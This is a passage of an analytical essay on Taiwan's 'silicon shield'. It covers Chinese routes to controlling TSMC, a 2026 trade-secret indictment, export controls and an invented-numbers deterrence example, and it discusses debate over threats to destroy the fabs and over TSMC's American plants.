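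A coerced purchase would avoid much of the problem Liu described, because nobody would have attacked the fabs. Foreign governments could still cut off supplies, but their own companies would need TSMC's chips, and Collins and Erickson think many of those companies would object. China could then reward or punish other countries through chip sales and forbid TSMC to build new plants abroad, so the purchase could achieve all four aims to some degree.

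Collins and Erickson consider the scenario improbable and suggest ways to make it harder. Taiwan's government could take a "golden share", which would let it veto any sale of control, and American authorities could try to invalidate sales made under military pressure. Taiwan has blocked Chinese buyers before, as when a national security review ended Tsinghua Unigroup's attempt, begun in 2015, to buy stakes in three Taiwanese chip-testing and packaging companies. The scenario works only if the West hesitates to impose sanctions, whereas Chen wanted China to act after the West had imposed them.

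Stealing TSMC's trade secrets is a more modest route than seizing the company, and it serves only the aim of learning its technology. On 20 July 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors announced that they had indicted a former TSMC deputy manager, surnamed Chen, for allegedly copying 21 documents on the company's core technologies, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 the manager worked with a Hong Kong national, who has since died, to set up a company in China that would analyze chipmaking materials. They are seeking seven years in prison. TSMC discovered the copying itself and recovered all the documents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Taiwan's TSMC Trade Secrets Saga* (2026).

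Charlene Chen (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*, counts four defendants, though most reports describe one. James (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*, reports that the case grew out of an investigation into an alleged spy network with links to China's military. That does not show that Beijing ordered the copying, and no court had ruled on the charges when the reports appeared. Herald Economy's *TSMC 기밀 중국에 넘기려다 덜미…대만 검찰, 前직원 징역 7년 구형* (2026) also reports an alleged plan to lure chip workers to China. That plan may have been the greater threat to TSMC, since engineers have practical experience that China could not get from 21 documents or a captured machine.

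## What does the threat do to the silicon shield?

The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's chip industry helps protect the island from attack. One claim is that China holds back because a war would cut off the Taiwanese chips its factories need. The other is that the United States and its allies would defend Taiwan because they need those chips too. Chen's speech bears mainly on the first claim. If sanctions had already cut China off from Taiwanese chips, an attack would no longer put that supply at risk.

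The journalist Craig Addison, who wrote about the silicon shield in 2000, meant protection by other countries. He thought the United States, Japan and Europe would not let China stop Taiwan's exports of computer hardware, according to Domino Theory's 2026 essay *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis*. Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* (2022) instead used the phrase to mean China's own dependence on Taiwan's chips. The Taipei Times reported Morris Chang's explanation on 60 Minutes that TSMC "provides many chips to the world", which fits either meaning.

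The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* argues that American reliance on the chips gives Washington a major stake in peace but does not make a war between China and Taiwan less likely.

### How much do China and the United States depend on Taiwan?

China bought 36% of its imported chips from Taiwan, according to an October 2022 interview with Taiwan's economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, carried by the Press Herald. In 2021, China imported $432 billion of chips, and Stimson Center's *Semiconductor Nationalism and the Global Chip Supply Chain* puts Taiwan's chip exports to the mainland at $155 billion, also 36% of the total.

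The Stimson Center's 2022 paper gives a figure of 70% for TSMC alone. It describes this in one place as a share of all the chips China's electronics industry needs and in another as a share of those Chinese companies cannot make themselves, so the 36% figure is safer to use. Chinese companies made only about 6% of the chips the country needed in 2020, according to the paper. All these figures predate the American export controls of October 2022, so they are a poor guide to how many advanced chips China still gets from Taiwan.

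The United States depended on Taiwan for a narrower range of chips, but more heavily. TSMC made 92% of the most advanced chips that American companies designed, according to the same paper. It held a record 72.5% of the world foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), up from just over half in 2022. Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). TSMC's share includes chips it makes outside Taiwan, so it slightly overstates dependence on the island.

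### A shield or a prize?

Some critics of the silicon shield argue that the fabs instead give China a reason to attack. Shih Jun-ji, a former vice premier of Taiwan, told a Taipei conference in December 2025 that TSMC gives the island bargaining power but also makes it a target. War on the Rocks, an American defense publication, argues that the incentives would favor invasion if TSMC could make its best chips using only Taiwanese supplies. On this view, the protection comes from TSMC's dependence on Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, which an invader could not seize along with the fabs.

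Others doubt that chips have much effect on whether Beijing would invade. *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024), from Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors a more restrained American foreign policy, calls the industry a weak incentive for an invasion. China claimed Taiwan long before the island made chips.

Chen's speech is some evidence for the prize argument, because it shows that a well-connected Chinese economist thought TSMC worth seizing. But it is poor evidence that TSMC would cause an invasion, because Chen proposed taking the company along with the island in response to sanctions. Domino Theory's essay says the speech framed the fabs as "military objectives", but that description makes Chen's advice on supply chains sound like a war plan. The speech better supports a narrower worry, that China would have less reason to leave Taiwan alone after losing access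 to Taiwanese chips.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose Beijing values control of Taiwan at 100 and intact fabs at another 30, but sees only a 10% chance of capturing them intact. The fabs then add 3 to the expected value of an attack. Suppose the war would do 90 in harm to China, and losing Taiwanese chip supplies another 25. The expected value of an attack is then 100 + 3 − 90 − 25 = −12. Holding back is worth 0, so China does better by not attacking.

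If sanctions have already cut off the chips, China has lost the 25 whether or not it attacks, so an attack yields 100 + 3 − 90 = +13. The value of the island and the losses from war haven't changed, but the sanctions have removed a penalty that was helping to deter China. Threatening to destroy the fabs removes only the 3.

| Value of an attack to China (invented numbers) | Chip supplies still flowing | Chip supplies already cut off |
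|---|---|---|
| Fabs might survive | −12 | +13 |
| Fabs certain to be destroyed | −15 | +10 |

Chen's condition for seizing TSMC, severe Western sanctions on China, matters more to the silicon shield than the choice of target. Governments that impose full sanctions over a smaller dispute cannot use them again to prevent an invasion.

The example leaves out the possibility that sanctions might end. If China could regain its chip supplies by holding back, an attack would end that chance. With these numbers, China would still prefer to hold back if it saw more than a 52% chance of recovering its supplies. Sanctions would therefore keep much of their deterrent effect if China believed that restraint could get them lifted. Chen expected Washington to contain China whatever it did, and so had little reason to believe this.

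The example also treats China's losses from war as fixed, although they depend partly on whether other countries would fight. If the United States stopped needing Taiwan's chips and China's expected losses fell below 78, China would gain from attacking even if chip supplies continued. Taiwan's political value may also be so large, or the losses from war so high, that chips would not affect China's decision.

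### Do export controls weaken the shield?

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of some advanced chips for AI and supercomputing, and tightened the rules on selling chipmaking equipment to Chinese companies. TSMC's shares soon had their worst day in 28 years. These controls were far narrower than the sanctions Chen had in mind, but they still reduced what China could lose by attacking Taiwan.

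How much the controls reduced the loss depends on which chips matter most to Beijing. In the example, an attack becomes worthwhile once the remaining loss falls from 25 to below 13, so the controls would have to remove about half of it. Wang expected a "minimal" effect on Taiwan and its chip industry because the controls left out consumer electronics, according to the Taipei Times. She was talking about business, but the exemption also meant many Chinese manufacturers still had supplies to lose.

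Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, think the AI race makes the controls more dangerous. American AI companies rely on Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, while the controls keep the best of those chips out of China. A war that stopped production would therefore hurt the United States more than China, and might let China catch up. The worked example leaves out this gain. If slowing American AI were worth more than 12 to Beijing, it would be better off attacking than not, even before any further sanctions.

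Powers-Riggs and Bresnick do not predict an invasion. They expect politics to remain the main factor in China's decision, and they doubt that outsiders know whether Xi Jinping believes a decisive AI breakthrough is near. Domino Theory's essay largely agrees about the danger. It places the first damage to the shield in 2019, when Washington restricted sales to Huawei.

In Quartz's *The U.S. and China are in a 'new Cold War'*, the security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch argues for denying China the means to make advanced chips. He recommends withholding chipmaking equipment and telling Beijing that it would never control TSMC's fabs, even if the United States stayed out of a war over Taiwan. That would make TSMC a less attractive target, but it does not address the worry about what China still has to lose. Anyone who thinks, as Defense Priorities does, that chips barely affect Beijing's decision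 has little reason for that worry.

The Biden administration tightened export controls several times up to 2024, but in January 2026 the Trump administration made it possible for Nvidia to sell China its H200, a powerful AI chip made by TSMC. Exports are capped at half the volume sold in the United States. Renewed sales might restore some of China's dependence, but Beijing has been trying to avoid that. In 2025 it discouraged companies from buying an earlier Nvidia chip and banned American AI chips from state-funded data centers, according to Domino Theory. If China became self-sufficient, the shield would weaken just as it does under export controls, and Washington could not reverse that self-sufficiency by relaxing its rules.

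The controls have probably weakened China's reasons for restraint, but only for the most advanced chips. Chen gave the speech more than four months before they came out, so the speech isn't evidence of how Beijing reacted to them.

### Should Taiwan threaten to destroy the fabs?

According to eeNews Europe, Chen might have been answering *Broken Nest*, a November 2021 article in *Parameters*, the US Army War College's journal. McKinney and Harris (2021) argued in it that the threat of American military intervention was becoming less credible as China's forces grew stronger. A Chinese analyst with navy connections had told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. They wanted to deter China by ensuring that even a successful conquest would do China more harm than good.

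The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg can stay whole beneath a broken nest. McKinney and Harris proposed a "targeted scorched-earth strategy" that would begin with a threat to destroy TSMC's facilities. To make the threat believable, they suggested that Taiwan might design an "automatic mechanism", triggered once Taiwan had confirmed an invasion. The United States would also plan to evacuate chip engineers. They cited Sweden's threat to destroy its iron ore mines if Nazi Germany invaded as a precedent.

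McKinney and Harris wanted to punish China for an invasion as well as deny it TSMC's fabs. TSMC was China's most important chip supplier, so destroying the fabs would stop much of Chinese industry in the middle of a war. They suggested that Taiwan could add to the damage by aiming missiles at chip plants on the mainland, including SMIC's in Shanghai, while the United States and its allies prepared a ban on chip exports to China. In return for China's restraint, Washington would reassure Beijing that it had no plans to support Taiwanese independence. McKinney and Harris conceded that no single punishment would be enough, and that their strategy meant accepting that China could probably conquer the island.

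The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* rejects the plan. It argues that China would want Taiwan just as much if the island were "a poor, agrarian society", so losing the fabs would not stop an invasion. It also says the United States could shut down captured fabs without bombing them, by withholding equipment and support. Talk of destroying them also helps Chinese propaganda. In March 2023 China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, accused Washington of secretly preparing a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan".

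The disagreement depends largely on whether Beijing believes it could keep the fabs running. If it sees only a 10% chance, the threat adds little, as the worked example shows. But if Chinese leaders expected a quick surrender, with an even chance of capturing working fabs and keeping their chips, an attack would yield 100 + 15 − 90 − 12.5 = +12.5. Certain destruction of the fabs would lower that to −15. McKinney and Harris's threat therefore makes most sense if China expects an easy victory. A believable threat to cut off supplies and servicing could have a similar effect without destroying the fabs.

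The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* also presents a chip embargo as the better option, partly because Taiwan would need TSMC's chips for its own missiles. Threatening the embargo would deter an invasion better than imposing it in advance.

### What have officials said about destroying them?

Taiwan's government has publicly rejected the idea of destroying TSMC. In October 2022, after Bloomberg reported on American contingency planning, Taiwan's security chief, Chen Ming-tong, told legislators that nobody would need to destroy the company because other countries could cut off its supplies. He compared a captured TSMC to a golden hen that would lay no golden eggs, according to Bloomberg's *No need to blow up TSMC in China war*. Defense Minister Chiu Kuo-cheng said there was "no such plot" to evacuate engineers and destroy the plants, according to Chung,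 in *Taiwan denies US has plan to evacuate chip engineers*.

Bloomberg reported that American war games had included the option of evacuating engineers. It also reported that some former officials wanted Washington to threaten to destroy the fabs, but that the government had no plans at the time to consider doing so. The US National Security Council estimated that losing TSMC could cost the world economy more than $1 trillion, which is a strong reason for caution.

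The best-known threats came from Americans who had no authority to order the destruction. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Donald Trump, said in March 2023 that the United States and its allies would never let the factories "fall into Chinese hands", according to Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan's chip plants if China invades* (2023). In May, Congressman Seth Moulton told a conference that the United States should warn China that "we're going to blow up TSMC" if it invaded. Michèle Flournoy, a former defense official, immediately objected that this would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. Chiu later said Taiwan's armed forces would not tolerate anyone bombing the island's facilities, Taiwan News reported.

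Moulton told the conference that he was describing a debate among American policymakers, not recommending the idea, according to FTV News, a Taiwanese broadcaster. A shortened clip spread on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Taiwan's premier said it took Moulton out of context. The episode supports the Council on Foreign Relations' point about propaganda, since the threat reached a Chinese audience without his qualification.

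### Was Chen answering the American article?

*Broken Nest* appeared six months before Chen's speech, and the technology site insideHPC covered it in January 2022, according to the Ash Center's *Global Semiconductor Supply Chains*. As an economist working on US-China relations, Chen could easily have seen the paper.

The content of the speech makes it less likely to be a reply to McKinney and Harris. In the translated passages, Chen does not mention their article, either of them, or any plan to destroy the fabs. A reply would need to explain how China could take TSMC before Taiwan blew it up, or why China should invade anyway. Chen instead complained about sanctions and the factories in America, both of which were in the news for other reasons. Global Times openly mentioned the 2021 paper when it discussed the idea in March 2023, in *US 'chip war' puts Taiwan's semiconductor sector in tough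 position* (2023). Chen may have known about the proposal, but there is no good evidence that the speech was a reply to it.

### Do AI and fabs abroad make Taiwan safer?

AI has made TSMC more important to the United States, which should strengthen the American interest in defending Taiwan. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) argues that Washington cannot secure its supply of AI chips without Taiwan's cooperation. But that dependence also means China could do the United States more harm by stopping production. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect China to be less tempted to do this as TSMC's American fabs take over more of the production, though they doubt the United States will become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030.

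American fabs make Taiwan safer in one way, by reducing what China could gain from cutting off the United States from Taiwan's chips, but they may also reduce America's reason to fight for the island. Moulton warned in 2023 that if Americans no longer needed Taiwan's chips, China would conclude that they would not "bother to defend" it.

Ketagalan Media's *Rethinking Taiwan's Silicon Shield in an Era of Managed Diffusion* (2026) disagrees with Moulton, arguing that tying Taiwanese production into the American economy gives the United States more reasons to prevent disruption. This argument is most convincing while most chips from the Arizona fabs still have to go to Taiwan for packaging and testing. It would be much weaker if the whole process moved to America. A later article on the same site, *From King Cotton to Managed Diffusion* (2026), stresses that the more indispensable Taiwan becomes,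 the harder other countries work to reduce their reliance on it.

Dependence on Taiwan's chips can also create resentment. The Lowy Institute's *Chips made Taiwan indispensable. AI can make it unstoppable* warns that Washington could use Taiwan's dominance to justify tariffs and costly concessions. Goldstein's *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026) warns that the shield could endanger the United States.

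Taiwan's leaders have begun to play down the shield. President Lai Ching-te told the news agency AFP in February 2026 that American support for the island came before its importance in chips. Deputy Foreign Minister Chen Ming-chi told Foreign Policy, "I'm not a true believer in the silicon shield," and pointed to Taiwan's geography and democracy instead. Polls cited by Domino Theory suggest that most Taiwanese still think moving production abroad weakens the shield. After TSMC expanded its American plans in July 2026, Taiwan's government promised to work to keep the company's most advanced technology on the island, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).
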